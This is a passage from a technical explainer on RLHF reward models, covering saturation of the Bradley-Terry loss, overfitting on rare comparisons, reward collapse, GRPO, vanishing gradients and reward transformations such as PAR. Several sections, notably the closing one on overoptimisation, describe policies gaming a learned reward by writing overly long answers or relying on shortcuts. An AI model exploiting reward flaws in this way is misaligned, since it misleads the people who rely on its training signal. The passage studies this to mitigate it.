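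The validation loss can rise simply because the scores are growing, even when ranking accuracy stays the same. Suppose that a model always ranks 90 per cent of held-out pairs correctly and that every held-out gap is as wide as the training gap in the table. The average held-out loss is 0.33 at t = 10, when the predicted probability is about 0.9 and so matches the accuracy. The loss then rises to 0.47 at t = 100, 0.69 at t = 1,000 (the same as for an untrained model) and 0.92 at t = 10,000. Nearly all of that 0.92 comes from the wrongly ranked tenth, because the loss on a wrong pair grows roughly in proportion to its gap.

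Soudry and colleagues' theorem assumes a linear predictor without an intercept, data that some vector can separate, and no regularisation. A scoring layer on a frozen network meets the first condition because the constant b cancels in the gap. It probably doesn't meet the second, because a vector with a few thousand entries can't generally fit 80,000 noisy labels. A full network with billions of parameters is much more likely to fit them all, but the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. Soudry and colleagues extend the theorem to a single weight layer of a deep network under restricted conditions, and Nacson and colleagues extend it to linear networks of any depth. Nacson and colleagues also find that the maximum-margin result holds for a large family of losses whose tails fall faster than any power of the gap, including the Bradley-Terry loss, and fails for heavier tails.

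### Comparisons that nobody made

If i, j and k are three responses to one prompt, the score gap between i and j equals the gap between i and k plus the gap between k and j. Training on the pairs (i, k) and (k, j) therefore determines the predicted preference probability for i over j, even if no annotator compared them. In *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025) study how much this probability moves when one of the other two changes slightly. They prove that the rate of change has no upper limit and becomes large when the other two probabilities are close to 0 or 1.

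In Xu and Kankanhalli's example, the data imply that i beats k with probability 0.99 and that k beats j with probability 0.02. Two training runs learn the second probability exactly but miss the first by 1 per cent in opposite directions, at 0.9999 and 0.9801. By their formula, the first run then predicts that i beats j with probability 0.995, and the second predicts 0.50. Xu and Kankanhalli give 0.96 for the first run, which slightly understates the difference.

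Continued training can cause this kind of change even within a single run. In the table above, the predicted probability of a one-sided pair rises from 0.99 at t = 100 to 0.9999 at t = 10,000. If the predicted probability that i is preferred to k rose by the same amount, while the probability that k is preferred to j stayed at 0.02, the probability that i is preferred to j would rise from about 0.67 to 0.995, but the loss on i and k would fall by only 0.01.

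The sensitive cases are those in which i and j both beat k by a wide margin (or both lose to it), so that the gap between i and j is a small difference between two large numbers. By Xu and Kankanhalli's area formula, the Bradley-Terry prediction changes more than twice as fast as a probability it is based on in about 7 per cent of the square of possible probability pairs, and more than ten times as fast in about 0.3 per cent. These shares are small, but saturation drives probabilities towards 0 and 1, where the sensitive regions lie. By the paper's formulas, the Plackett-Luce model's sensitive regions cover at most one twenty-fourth of the corresponding square at the twofold threshold.

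A one-unit change in the score gap between i and k changes the gap between i and j by one unit, whatever the starting point. The sensitivity arises because probabilities of 0.9801 and 0.9999 look alike but correspond to gaps of 3.9 and 9.2. A near-certain comparison places almost no restriction on the size of its gap, so other influences determine it. Suppose i has beaten k ten times and j has beaten k once, with no labels the other way, and each response has its own free score. Both gaps grow as log t, and the difference between them tends to log 10, or 2.3. The model then predicts that i beats j with probability 0.91 because annotators happened to see i more often.

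### One label among a thousand

In the three-option example from Zhu and colleagues, the true gap between the first option and each of the other two is 1. About 731 of the thousand comparisons between the first and second options favour the first, so the fitted gap is log(731/269), or 1.0. The first and third options are compared only once, so their fitted gap is infinite whichever option the label favours.

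We can use the growth law to work out how long the damage takes. Suppose the lone label is wrong, each option has a free score starting at zero, and the loss is an average over all 1,001 comparisons. By t = 10, the gap between the first two options is close to 1, which puts the first option about half a point above the third. The lone label pushes the third option up with only a thousandth of the weight, so the third option doesn't overtake the first until about t = 600. The average training loss falls by only about 0.0003 over that interval, even though the highest-scoring option changes from the right one to a wrong one.

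Zhu and colleagues turn the example into a theorem. For any dataset size n above 500, they construct a three-option problem in which fully minimising the training loss has a probability of at least 0.09 of making the expected loss on new comparisons arbitrarily large. Each comparison has a 1/n chance of involving the third option, so exactly one comparison involves it in about 37 per cent of datasets. That comparison's label is wrong in 27 per cent of those datasets. As the number of rarely compared options grows, the probability of such a failure approaches 1.

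This may explain why, according to Zhu and colleagues, InstructGPT's developers found that a reward model can generally train for only one epoch, or one pass through the data, after which its loss on test comparisons can rise. In a single pass, each comparison changes the scores only once, so the rare ones don't have time to build up a large gap. Zhu and colleagues prove a simple version of this, in which one gradient step from equal scores ranks the options by wins minus losses. In the example with the wrong label, those totals are 461, −462 and 1, so the first option is far ahead.

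Stopping after one epoch also leaves well-supported score gaps smaller than their true size. One alternative, pessimistic estimation, subtracts a penalty from the scores of options with few comparisons, but its guarantee requires bounded scores. In the three-option example the score is infinite, so it remains infinite after subtracting a finite penalty.

### Labels that move towards the model

Zhu and colleagues' own method, iterative data smoothing, changes the labels during training. Each comparison starts with a hard label y = 1 for the response the annotator chose. After every epoch, the method moves the label part of the way to the model's current prediction:

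new y = (1 − κ) · y + κ · σ(Δ)

The rate κ lies between 0 and 1, and the next epoch trains on the softened labels. With a soft label y, the push on the gap Δ is y − σ(Δ), which is zero when the prediction σ(Δ) equals the label.

Whether a pair's scores or its labels change faster depends on how many comparisons the pair has. With many comparisons, the scores reach the correct gap before the labels have moved much. If a pair has only one comparison, its label falls to about one half while its scores have hardly moved, because a model with equal scores predicts one half. The method therefore ignores rare comparisons without having to count how often each pair was compared.

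A short calculation shows that this also removes the infinite gap. Take one pair by itself, let p be the share of its original labels that favour the first response, and let ρ be the speed of the labels divided by the speed at which the pair's comparisons move its gap. Each unit of growth in the gap then goes with a fall of ρ in the average label, so movement stops when

σ(Δ) = p − ρ · Δ

This has a finite solution even for p = 1. If ρ is 0.01 for the pair with a thousand comparisons, it is 10 for the pair with one. The gap for the first pair then settles at 0.95 instead of 1, and the gap for the second at 0.05 instead of growing to infinity.

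Zhu and colleagues analyse a cruder approximation, in which all comparisons of a pair share one soft label. This approximation settles only when the gap is zero and the label is one half, so every gap would eventually disappear. Their accuracy guarantee therefore covers only the limited period of training when the scores have settled and the labels have barely moved. The published algorithm gives each comparison its own label, and the equation above suggests that it would preserve well-supported gaps indefinitely.

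The first tests of the method used simulated problems with 10 and 20 options and 60 comparisons. Under ordinary training, the loss on the true preferences began to rise after a while, but under the new method it fell until it converged. Pessimistic estimation also overfitted. The tests used only one random seed, so they illustrate the effect more than they measure it.

The second test used language models and the prompts and responses from Anthropic's Helpfulness and Harmlessness dataset. A reward model with 6 billion parameters served as the gold reward and relabelled the comparisons by sampling from its Bradley-Terry probabilities. Reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters were then trained on these labels. With ordinary training they began to overfit after one or two epochs, while the loss of the smoothed models kept falling. When a policy with 125 million parameters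 was trained against each kind of reward model, the gold reward declined after a few thousand steps with the ordinary model but kept rising with the smoothed one. Each reward model was taken from the epoch with the lowest evaluation loss, so stopping the ordinary one early did not prevent the decline.

Two features of the experiment favour the method. First, the labels contained exactly the random noise that the Bradley-Terry model assumes, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that systematic bias in human labels may contribute to the same problems. Second, they found it helpful to return to the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss at the end of each epoch, which by itself limits how far the loss can rise. The experiment also falls well outside the theorem's slow-label conditions, because with κ = 0.7 the labels moved most of the way to the prediction in a single epoch.

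### Where the growth goes in a network

The score gap Δ between two responses can widen because the scoring vector u gets longer or because the responses' internal states move apart. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that it widens mostly because the states move apart. After reward-model training, the length of u was still within about 2 per cent of its initial value of 1 in models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.2 families. The paper attributes this to the gradient on u, which has size σ(−Δ) · D, where D is the distance between the two internal states. D is small early in training, and by the time it is large, σ(−Δ) has shrunk.

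The distance between internal states grew throughout the epoch and varied more from pair to pair, with some pairs ending up very far apart. Hong and colleagues argue that the resulting spread in the lengths of the internal states is the main cause of poor generalisation. They call the problem overoptimisation, but at this stage they measure overfitting, in which accuracy improves on familiar kinds of comparison and stalls or falls on others.

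Their remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation, adds to the loss a penalty proportional to the square of the batch's average score. They say that it restrains extreme scores, but a batch with scores of 100 and −100 would incur no penalty. They also give a gradient for each response that is proportional to that response's own score, but the derivative of the printed penalty is proportional to the batch average and is the same for every response. The penalty therefore pushes the two scores in a pair equally and has no direct effect on their gap.

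The penalty still limits the general level of the scores for each prompt, which the Bradley-Terry loss leaves free. Because batches are random, keeping every batch average near zero discourages the model from scoring all of a prompt's responses very high or very low. Hong and colleagues measured a reduction in the dispersion of the internal states, but it is unclear how the penalty produces it.

To test generalisation, they took ArmoRM, an existing reward model, as the gold reward and trained on 51,200 comparisons from UltraFeedback, whose responses come from 17 language models. Four evaluation sets varied what was new:

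| Evaluation set | Prompts | Models that wrote the responses |
|---|---|---|
| In-domain | seen in training | seen in training |
| Prompt-disjoint | new | seen in training |
| Response-disjoint | seen in training | new |
| Mutual-disjoint | new | new |

New response models reduced agreement with the gold reward more than new prompts did. For one plain Bradley-Terry reward model, Kendall's τ, which measures agreement between two rankings and is 1 when they are identical, fell from 0.705 on new prompts to 0.587 when the response models were new as well. The penalised models agreed best with the gold reward in all four settings, and their advantage grew with model size. A loss that also pushed preferred scores above zero and rejected scores below it did worse than plain Bradley-Terry, as the dispersion account predicts. But dividing the scores by the size of the internal states, which should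 also counter the growth, did worse in every setting, so that size seems to carry useful information.

They then trained two 1.5-billion-parameter policies, each against a different one of these reward models. The policy trained with the plain model stopped improving in gold reward in the second half of the run, while the other kept improving.

The results are more mixed for a larger reward model, based on Llama-3.1-8B and trained on the Skywork preference data. The figures below are percentage accuracies on RM-Bench, a benchmark that sorts comparisons by difficulty.

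| Penalty weight | Hard | Normal | Easy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.8 | 74.0 | 88.4 | 70.1 |
| 0.0001 | 47.9 | 74.3 | 87.4 | 69.9 |
| 0.001 | 52.1 | 73.5 | 85.0 | 70.2 |
| 0.01 | 55.7 | 72.5 | 81.9 | 70.0 |

A stronger penalty raised accuracy on hard pairs and lowered it on easy ones, with no overall gain. Hong and colleagues consider this trade-off worthwhile because earlier work found that accuracy on hard pairs best predicts the quality of the trained policy, while accuracy on easy pairs hardly predicts it. The unpenalised model in the first row is a checkpoint published by other developers, so differences in training may partly explain why its results differ.

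A policy trained against the reward model with a penalty weight of 0.001 had a length-corrected win rate of 9.02 per cent on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 judges the answers, compared with 8.41 per cent for the policy trained against the plain reward model. The paper's abstract gives this as a 7 per cent increase, which is relative. The absolute difference is 0.6 points and may be noise. Answer length changed much more clearly, averaging 1,337 in the benchmark's length measure with the penalty, 2,180 without it and 2,247 before reinforcement learning.

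### Scores with a ceiling

If a developer confines scores to a fixed range, for example by passing them through a logistic function, the gaps between them cannot grow indefinitely. *Reward Collapse in Aligning Large Language Models* (Song, Cai and colleagues, 2023) studies this case with scores between 0 and 1. For each prompt, training maximises the sum of U(rᵢ − rⱼ) over all pairs in which the annotator ranked response i above response j, where U is an increasing utility function. Choosing U(z) = log σ(z) gives the Bradley-Terry loss with its sign reversed.

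The only information about the prompt in the sum is the annotator's ranking, so a set of scores that maximises it for one ranking of five responses also does so for every other ranking of five. A network flexible enough to reach the maximum on every prompt will therefore assign the same five scores to the answers about New Zealand's capital as to five stories about a best friend. Song and colleagues call this reward collapse. They would prefer scores near 0 or 1 for the factual question and a continuous spread for the stories.

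Their theorem requires U to be strictly increasing and strongly concave, meaning that its curvature stays above some positive amount. The maximising scores are then unique, and a model whose total utility is close to the maximum must have scores close to them on every training prompt, apart from a constant that may differ between prompts. Log σ(z) meets the condition for gaps between −1 and 1, but not over the whole number line, because its curvature approaches zero as the gap grows. Without bounds on the scores there is no maximum, so the theorem does not cover the usual unbounded reward model. The cause is still present there, because if every response had its own free score, starting at zero, the scores for prompts with the same number of ranked responses would follow exactly the same path.

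The final scores may not preserve the ranking. For five responses and U(z) = log σ(z), the best scores are 1, 1, 0.5, 0 and 0. The second response ties with the first because the three responses below it push its score up more strongly than the first pushes it down, so its score rises to the maximum of 1. Song and colleagues prove that, as the number of responses grows, a fixed share of the scores ends up at each extreme. For this function, at least 35 per cent end up at 0 and at least 35 per cent at 1.

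Other utility functions produce different score distributions. With U(z) = z, half the scores end at 0 and half at 1. U(z) = −1/z spreads them evenly across the range, and U(z) = log z gives a distribution that is denser towards both ends. With each function, the distribution is the same for every prompt.

In the first experiment, a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained for ten epochs on 128 prompts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, each with five ranked responses. The score patterns of different prompts gradually converged. The dataset was very small and training usually lasts only one epoch, so the experiment shows that collapse can happen in a language model but not how common it is.

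The second experiment used 8,192 training questions and defined a response's true reward as its length in words. Questions marked as open-ended had eight responses spread between 10 and 80 words, and those marked as closed-ended had responses clustered around 30 or 60. With the log σ utility, scaled to σ(4z), the scores for both kinds of question converged on the same distribution, in which the top two scores were equal, as were the bottom two. The same happened on 16 test questions.

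Song and colleagues choose U according to the prompt, using z for closed-ended questions and −1/z for open-ended ones. This kept the two distributions apart in training and on the test questions. But someone first has to classify each prompt, and the developer then has to decide how widely the scores should spread, because the annotators' rankings contain no information about it. Song and colleagues did not train a policy on the new scores.

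## How the size and spread of scores change the policy

Under a KL penalty, the best policy is π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z. Comparing two responses removes Z:

log [π*(B)/π*(A)] = log [π_ref(B)/π_ref(A)] + [r(B) − r(A)]/β

Multiplying every score by c makes the last term c times as large, and so does dividing β by c. Both changes therefore lead to the same best policy.

Late reward-model training can act like multiplying all the scores by a constant, because the gaps between scores keep growing after the ranking is correct. If every gap doubled between two checkpoints, the optimal policy for the later scores with β = 0.1 would be the same as for the earlier scores with β = 0.05. In practice the gaps grow unevenly, so the equivalence is only approximate.

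In the sky example with β = 1, doubling the scores from 2, 1 and 0 to 4, 2 and 0 changes the best policy's probabilities from 0.53, 0.29 and 0.18 to 0.80, 0.16 and 0.04. At scores of 10, 5 and 0, response A already has a probability of 0.99, and doubling the scores again raises it only to 0.9999. The policy concentrates on A at these scores because the reference policy already produced A, the best response, a fifth of the time.

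### When the preferred response is improbable

Suppose that, for another prompt, response B is e⁶⁰ times less likely than response A under the reference policy. Such ratios are common because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If both responses have 200 tokens and each token of B is about 26 per cent less likely than its counterpart in A, the ratio is about e⁶⁰. Suppose also that annotators prefer B and β is 0.1.

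| Score gap r(B) − r(A) | Loss on the pair | Gap divided by β | log [π*(B)/π*(A)] |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0067 | 50 | −10 |
| 6 | 0.0025 | 60 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.0009 | 70 | +10 |

The best policy still favours A by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, when the gap is 5, but favours B by the same factor when the gap is 7. Between these two gaps, the loss on the pair falls by less than 0.006 and ranking accuracy does not change. Under the growth law for a single pair, the gap passes 5 at about t = 150 and 7 at about t = 1,100, so the best policy could switch from favouring A to favouring B well after the reward model's loss curve had flattened.

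A real policy may never reach this optimum, because it would have to sample B before it could learn B's score. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove that for a limited time, rewards on improbable responses hardly affect policy training, even with exact gradients. This happens because a response's contribution to a softmax policy's gradient is proportional to its probability. Their proof assumes a single prompt, a linear policy and no KL penalty.

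With feature vectors of length 1 and rewards between −1 and 1, their formula guarantees that until about t = 5.5, changing the reward of a response with probability e⁻⁶⁰ shifts the policy by at most 0.01 in total variation distance (the largest difference in the probability of any event). After that, the shift may be larger. A policy could also approach B in stages, if responses partway between A and B score well and are common enough to sample. The table therefore shows the optimum, but how close a run gets to it depends on the run's length and the responses it samples.

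### Procedures that ignore scale

Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores affects the choice, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 select the same response as scores of 200, 100 and 0. The returned response must be one of the n samples, so no response can become more than n times as likely as it was under the reference policy. With 402 samples, the most that Xie and colleagues drew, B's probability would be at most e⁻⁵⁴, whatever its score.

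Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm for language models, removes the scale in a different way. It samples a group of responses to each prompt and turns their scores into advantages, which determine how strongly each response's probability rises or falls:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Multiplying every score by the same positive number leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged, because each score's difference from the group mean and the group's standard deviation grow by the same factor. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give advantages of 1.22, 0 and −1.22, as do scores of 20, 10 and 0. Unlike best-of-n, GRPO still responds to relative spacing, so scores of 10, 1 and 0 give advantages of 1.41, −0.59 and −0.82. In a group of two, only the order matters, because the advantages are 1 and −1 for any gap.

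The effect of a KL penalty depends on where the developer puts it. In *Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* (2026), the GRPO objective has the penalty as a separate term, outside the advantage. Larger scores then leave the advantages unchanged, so they do not weaken the penalty, and β sets the price of moving away relative to standardised scores. *Diffusion Alignment Beyond KL* (2026) describes the other arrangement, which subtracts the penalty from the reward before computing advantages. The quantity that enters the group is then

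c · r(y) − β · log [π(y)/π_ref(y)]

Dividing this by its standard deviation cancels only a factor common to both terms. The penalty's weight relative to the scores is β/c, so larger scores weaken the penalty as they do in the original formula.

Even with the penalty outside the advantage, GRPO does not generally converge to the exponential formula for π*. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) finds that GRPO's usual penalty behaves like a KL divergence taken in the reverse direction. According to the same paper, the objective becomes similar to that of standard RLHF if GRPO uses the ordinary KL divergence and subtracts the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation, so the size of the scores affects the policy again.

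Standardising is a drawback when all the responses in a group are about equally good. Scores of 5.02, 5.01 and 5.00 also give advantages of 1.22, 0 and −1.22, so GRPO weights a difference that may be noise as heavily as a gap of several points.

### When the policy's own samples score alike

Without such standardising, a policy's gradient can vanish for a reason that has nothing to do with saturation. Suppose each response has its own logit, the adjustable number that a softmax turns into a probability, and let V be the policy's average score. With no KL penalty, the gradient of V with respect to the logit of response y is

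π(y) · (r(y) − V)

A response contributes a large gradient only if the policy often produces it and its score is far from the average. Suppose a policy gives the right answer, which scores 1, once in a million samples, and otherwise gives wrong answers, which score −1. The right answer's gradient is then about 0.000002, even though nearly all of the possible improvement remains.

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove a general version for policies that generate text token by token. For rewards between −1 and 1, the size of the gradient for one prompt is at most

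6 · L · J · s^(2/3)

where s is the standard deviation of the reward across the policy's own responses, L is the response length, and J measures how sensitive the logits are to the network's weights. If s falls by a factor of 1,000, the bound falls by a factor of 100. The average reward does not appear in it, so the gradient can vanish for a very bad policy as well as for a very good one.

The same reward model can produce both saturation, which requires large score gaps on the training comparisons, and this effect, which requires small gaps between the policy's responses. For example, it might separate its training pairs by 10 points but give nearly equal scores to the policy's responses. Adam doesn't solve the problem, because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch, and prompts with varied rewards still contribute most of that gradient.

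Razin and colleagues looked for the effect in GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, using the small language models GPT-2 and T5-base. Three of the datasets contained many prompts on which the starting model's rewards were low and hardly varied. They then compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains directly on example answers. On NarrativeQA, a dataset of questions about stories, the correlation between the initial standard deviation of a prompt's rewards and the change in its reward was 0.48 under reinforcement learning and 0.05 under supervised fine-tuning.

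Those prompts might have been hard to explore, so the researchers also built classification tasks with few enough outputs to compute the exact gradient. They first trained networks to spread their probability over several labels for each example, then for some examples rewarded only a label outside that set. Reinforcement learning still failed to reach a high reward on those examples in a reasonable time, while supervised fine-tuning succeeded quickly. For a simple linear model, they proved that reinforcement learning needs time at least on the order of 1/s², while supervised fine-tuning needs at most on the order of log(1/s).

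On GRUE, a short phase of supervised fine-tuning helped, but higher learning rates, a different sampling temperature and a bonus for varied outputs did not. On NarrativeQA, after a phase with 40 per cent of the usual steps and 1 per cent of the labelled inputs, reinforcement learning reached 96 per cent of the reward it reached after a full phase. None of these experiments used rewards learned from human feedback.

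### Why a more accurate reward model can teach worse

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, extends the analysis to learned rewards. It uses the reward variance, which is the square of s and equals half the average squared score gap between two independent samples from the policy. Ranking accuracy does not depend on the size of these gaps, so a reward model can have perfect accuracy and almost no variance.

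Their first theorem gives a minimum training time for raising the average reward on a prompt by a chosen amount. This minimum is proportional to the −1/3 power of the reward variance averaged over the training prompts, so it doubles when that average falls eightfold. The theorem assumes exact gradients, infinitesimally small steps and rewards between −1 and 1, and it holds with or without a KL penalty. It applies to the gold reward as well as the proxy, because a policy that hardly changes cannot improve much on either.

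The theorem does not imply that high reward variance makes training fast. *MMR1* (2025) does show that under REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, the expected improvement on a prompt is at least proportional to its reward variance. That analysis omits the KL penalty.

The second theorem in Razin and colleagues' 2025 paper applies to policies in which each response has its own logit. For any starting policy, there is a reward model that ranks every response correctly but gives nearly the same score to all the responses the policy is likely to produce. Under that model, the gold reward takes arbitrarily long to rise. There is also a reward model that ranks almost every pair wrongly but scores one good response far above the rest. Under that model, if the KL penalty is small enough, the gold reward takes at most on the order of 1/p time to rise, where p is the good response's initial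 probability.

These are existence results, and they don't imply that accuracy is harmful. The full theorem covers almost any pair of accuracy levels, so fast and slow reward models exist at nearly every level. The same paper proves that no reward model can beat a perfectly accurate one in best-of-n sampling, where only the order of the scores matters.

The main experiment used ArmoRM as the gold reward and a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy. The researchers trained five reward models on different mixtures of on-policy pairs, sampled from the starting policy, and off-policy pairs from UltraFeedback, all labelled by the gold reward. They built a sixth by shrinking the gaps between the gold reward's scores without changing their order. They normalised every reward to the same scale to make the variances comparable.

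| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on policy's samples | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.630 |
| 75% on-policy pairs | 0.616 | 0.656 | 0.732 |
| 50% on-policy pairs | 0.555 | 0.640 | 0.758 |
| 25% on-policy pairs | 0.438 | 0.616 | 0.754 |
| 0% on-policy pairs | 0.314 | 0.587 | 0.762 |
| Compressed gold reward | 0.111 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
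| Gold reward | 0.256 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Training on the compressed gold reward raised the true gold reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models did. During the first couple of epochs, training on a learned proxy raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself. After one epoch, the correlation between reward variance and the increase in gold reward was 0.83, compared with −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's samples and −0.51 for accuracy on UltraFeedback. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

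The correlations rest on very few reward models, including one that the researchers built to have perfect accuracy and low variance. Among the five trained models, variance and accuracy on the policy's samples rise together, so it is unclear from these five which of the two helped. The comparison with the compressed reward is stronger evidence, because that reward ranks responses in the same order as the gold reward and differs only in the gaps between scores. But the advantage of the less accurate models was temporary, since the gold reward levelled off sooner when the policy was trained on a proxy, and sometimes fell.

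A second experiment paired several language models with four public reward models. The best reward model depended on the language model, as a third theorem predicts. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every starting policy and produced the largest rise in proxy reward, but it was too inaccurate to produce the best gold reward.

Multiplying all the scores by c raises the variance by c², but does not make a reward model better for training a policy. Razin and colleagues point out that scaling amplifies the noise in gradient estimates along with the gradient, and in preliminary tests it did not change their results. So the growth of scores late in reward-model training would not by itself fix a reward model that gives the policy's samples overly similar scores. *ReDit* (2025) adds random noise to the rewards and reports faster training. Noise that averages zero does not change the expected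 reward, so it cannot change the expected gradient of the plain objective. Any benefit must come from something else, such as how the algorithm normalises rewards.

Shang and colleagues give another reason why some scoring errors speed up learning. Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.001, a mediocre response has a reward of 0.5 and a probability of 0.3, and the rest have a reward of 0. The average reward is 0.151, so the gradient on the mediocre response's logit is about 0.105, more than 120 times the gradient on the best one's. Training shifts probability to the mediocre response, which lowers the reward variance, and progress can then stall for an arbitrarily long time. A reward model that wrongly gave the mediocre response 0 would avoid this. Shang and colleagues built versions of ranking accuracy that account for such effects, and these typically predicted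 the trained policy's quality better than ordinary accuracy did, though sometimes still weakly.

### Flattening high scores before policy training

A developer can also change the scores after the reward model is finished. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, replace the score r with

u = log σ(r − r_ref)

where r_ref is the score of a reference response to the same prompt. They call a response good if an annotator would prefer it to the reference response, which under the Bradley-Terry model has probability σ(r − r_ref). They want a policy proportional to π_ref(y) · P(good)^(1/β), and comparing this with the formula for π* gives u = log P(good).

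This is the Bradley-Terry loss with its sign reversed, so its slope is the same weight, σ(−Δ), with Δ now measured from the reference response. The transformation is meant to make the reward saturate during policy training. Far below the reference, an extra point of score adds almost a full point of reward, while at 5 points above it, an extra point adds less than 0.007.

Wang and colleagues compare two responses that beat the reference with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999. With β = 1, raw scores multiply the second response's odds relative to the first by 10, and transformed scores multiply them by 1.01. With β = 0.1, the factor is about 11 billion for raw scores and 1.09 for transformed scores. The reward model's estimates are probably not reliable enough to distinguish 0.99 from 0.999, so the raw scores may turn noise into an enormous preference.

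In the example with the ratio of e⁶⁰, suppose A is the reference response. Its transformed reward is then log 0.5, or about −0.69, and B's cannot exceed 0. With β = 0.1, B can gain at most a factor of e^6.93 over A, so the best policy favours A by a factor of about e⁵³ whether the raw gap is 5 or 7.

The choice of reference matters because the reward model's scores contain an arbitrary constant for each prompt. For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used variations of "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, they used an estimate of the 85th percentile of the starting policy's scores on the prompt. Results got worse when they applied the log-sigmoid without centring the scores first. Centring alone changed nothing, as expected, because adding a constant to every score for a prompt does not change the best policy.

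Their experiments used Anthropic's Helpfulness and Harmlessness data and a small PaLM 2 policy. Two other models judged the outputs, and policies trained on the transformed reward had higher win rates at every KL divergence from the starting policy. Comparing at equal KL matters because a transformation that shrinks the scores also acts like a larger β. These policies also relied less on shortcuts, such as formatting answers as lists or telling people to consult a professional. One of the judges was trained on the same preference data as the reward model, so it may share some of its errors.

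The transformation also helps when a developer adds two rewards together. Suppose one response has a 0.9 probability of beating its references on each of helpfulness and harmlessness, while another has probabilities of 0.45 and 0.99. Their raw scores add up to the same total, because a very high score on one measure makes up for a poor one on the other. With β = 1, the transformed scores give the balanced response 1.8 times as much weight as the other. The transformation also changes best-of-n selection, since the ranking of responses by summed score depends on how each score is scaled.

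Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, use the probability itself, σ(r − r_ref), averaged over several reference responses, as the reward. They call this Preference as Reward (PAR). It lies between 0 and 1. It changes fastest when a response scores the same as the reference, which is where training starts, and more slowly as the score rises or falls from there.

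The method is partly meant to stabilise the critic, a second network that the algorithm PPO trains to predict future reward. Very large rewards make the critic's targets vary widely and can destabilise it. Fu and colleagues prove a limit on this variance, but with their discount factor of 0.999 the limit is a million, which is too high to justify the method, so the support for it comes from experiments.

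A 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 policy was trained for one epoch with PPO. A language model then judged its responses against the starting policy's on AlpacaEval 2.0, with a correction for length.

| Reward given to PPO | Win rate, % | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1 | 2,008 |
| Score standardised by running mean and standard deviation | 0.03 | 3,183 |
| Score clipped to one standard deviation around running mean | 0.0 | 3,096 |
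| Score rescaled by running minimum and maximum | 67.0 | 1,159 |
| Log-sigmoid of centred score | 47.6 | 1,556 |
| PAR | 70.8 | 1,207 |

Rescaling by the minimum and maximum did almost as well as PAR, although at any moment it is linear and so does not flatten high scores. Dividing scores by their range has the same effect on the optimum as multiplying the KL weight by that range, and the weight in these runs was only 0.005. Much of PAR's advantage over raw scores may therefore come from shrinking the rewards relative to the KL penalty. In a separate test on raw scores, raising the KL weight from 0.01 to 0.1 also improved the win rate. Clipping probably failed because its ceiling rose with the running mean.

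A bounded reward still allows large policy changes if β is small. PAR can raise a response's reward by at most 0.5 above that of an average reference response. This can increase the response's probability relative to the average one by a factor of up to e⁵ with β = 0.1, or e¹⁰⁰ with β = 0.005. The larger factor would easily outweigh B's initial disadvantage of e⁶⁰.

Fu and colleagues found that PAR did little to improve the best checkpoint. Its main benefit was keeping the policy good for longer, so it mattered less exactly when training stopped. With Qwen3-4B-Base, training on raw scores did not collapse either, and PAR's advantage was less clear.

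Flattening also removes information. Two responses that score 5 and 7 points above the reference differ by 2 in raw score but by only 0.006 after either transformation, so the policy has little incentive to prefer the second response even if it is better. The reward variance between the two falls by a factor of about 120,000. By Razin and colleagues' analysis, learning therefore slows once most of the policy's samples are well above the reference. A higher reference delays this, but one that is too high leaves the scores almost unchanged under the log-sigmoid. PAR also flattens low scores, so it gives only a weak training signal on prompts where the policy does far worse than the reference, while the log-sigmoid keeps nearly the full signal there.

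GRPO can undo the flattening because it standardises rewards within each group. If a group consists of those two responses, their advantages are 1 and −1 whether the rewards are transformed or raw. PAR made less difference under GRPO than under PPO. Fu and colleagues attribute this to GRPO's lack of a critic, but the standardising may also contribute.

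## Overoptimisation against a reward model that has stopped learning

Developers usually train the reward model first, then freeze it and train the policy against its scores. Suppose annotators compared answers of 50 to 200 words, and the better answer was usually the longer one. The reward model learns to add 2 points for every 100 words, which helps it rank the training pairs correctly, so their score gaps widen and the gradient shrinks. During policy training, longer answers earn higher scores, and the policy comes to write answers of 1,000 words, each of which gets 16 more points for length than a 200-word answer. People would find these answers tedious, but annotators never compared any that long, so the reward model hasn't learned to score them lower.

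Unfreezing the reward model would not fix this without labels on what the policy now writes. None of the old comparisons contains a 1,000-word answer, so further training on them gives no direct evidence about such answers, even if the gradient is at full strength.

How much a reward model learns from a fresh label depends on its error. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) measures this error as the predicted probability that one response is preferred minus the true probability. If the model scores a 1,000-word answer 16 points above a 200-word one but annotators would all choose the shorter answer, the error is almost 1, the largest possible. If annotators would all confirm a ranking that the model already makes with a gap of 5 points, the error is 0.007. Fresh comparisons therefore produce a large gradient only where the model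 has the order wrong or its confidence is badly off. Comparing two 1,000-word answers would not expose the model's bias toward length, because both get the same length bonus and it cancels in the gap between their scores.

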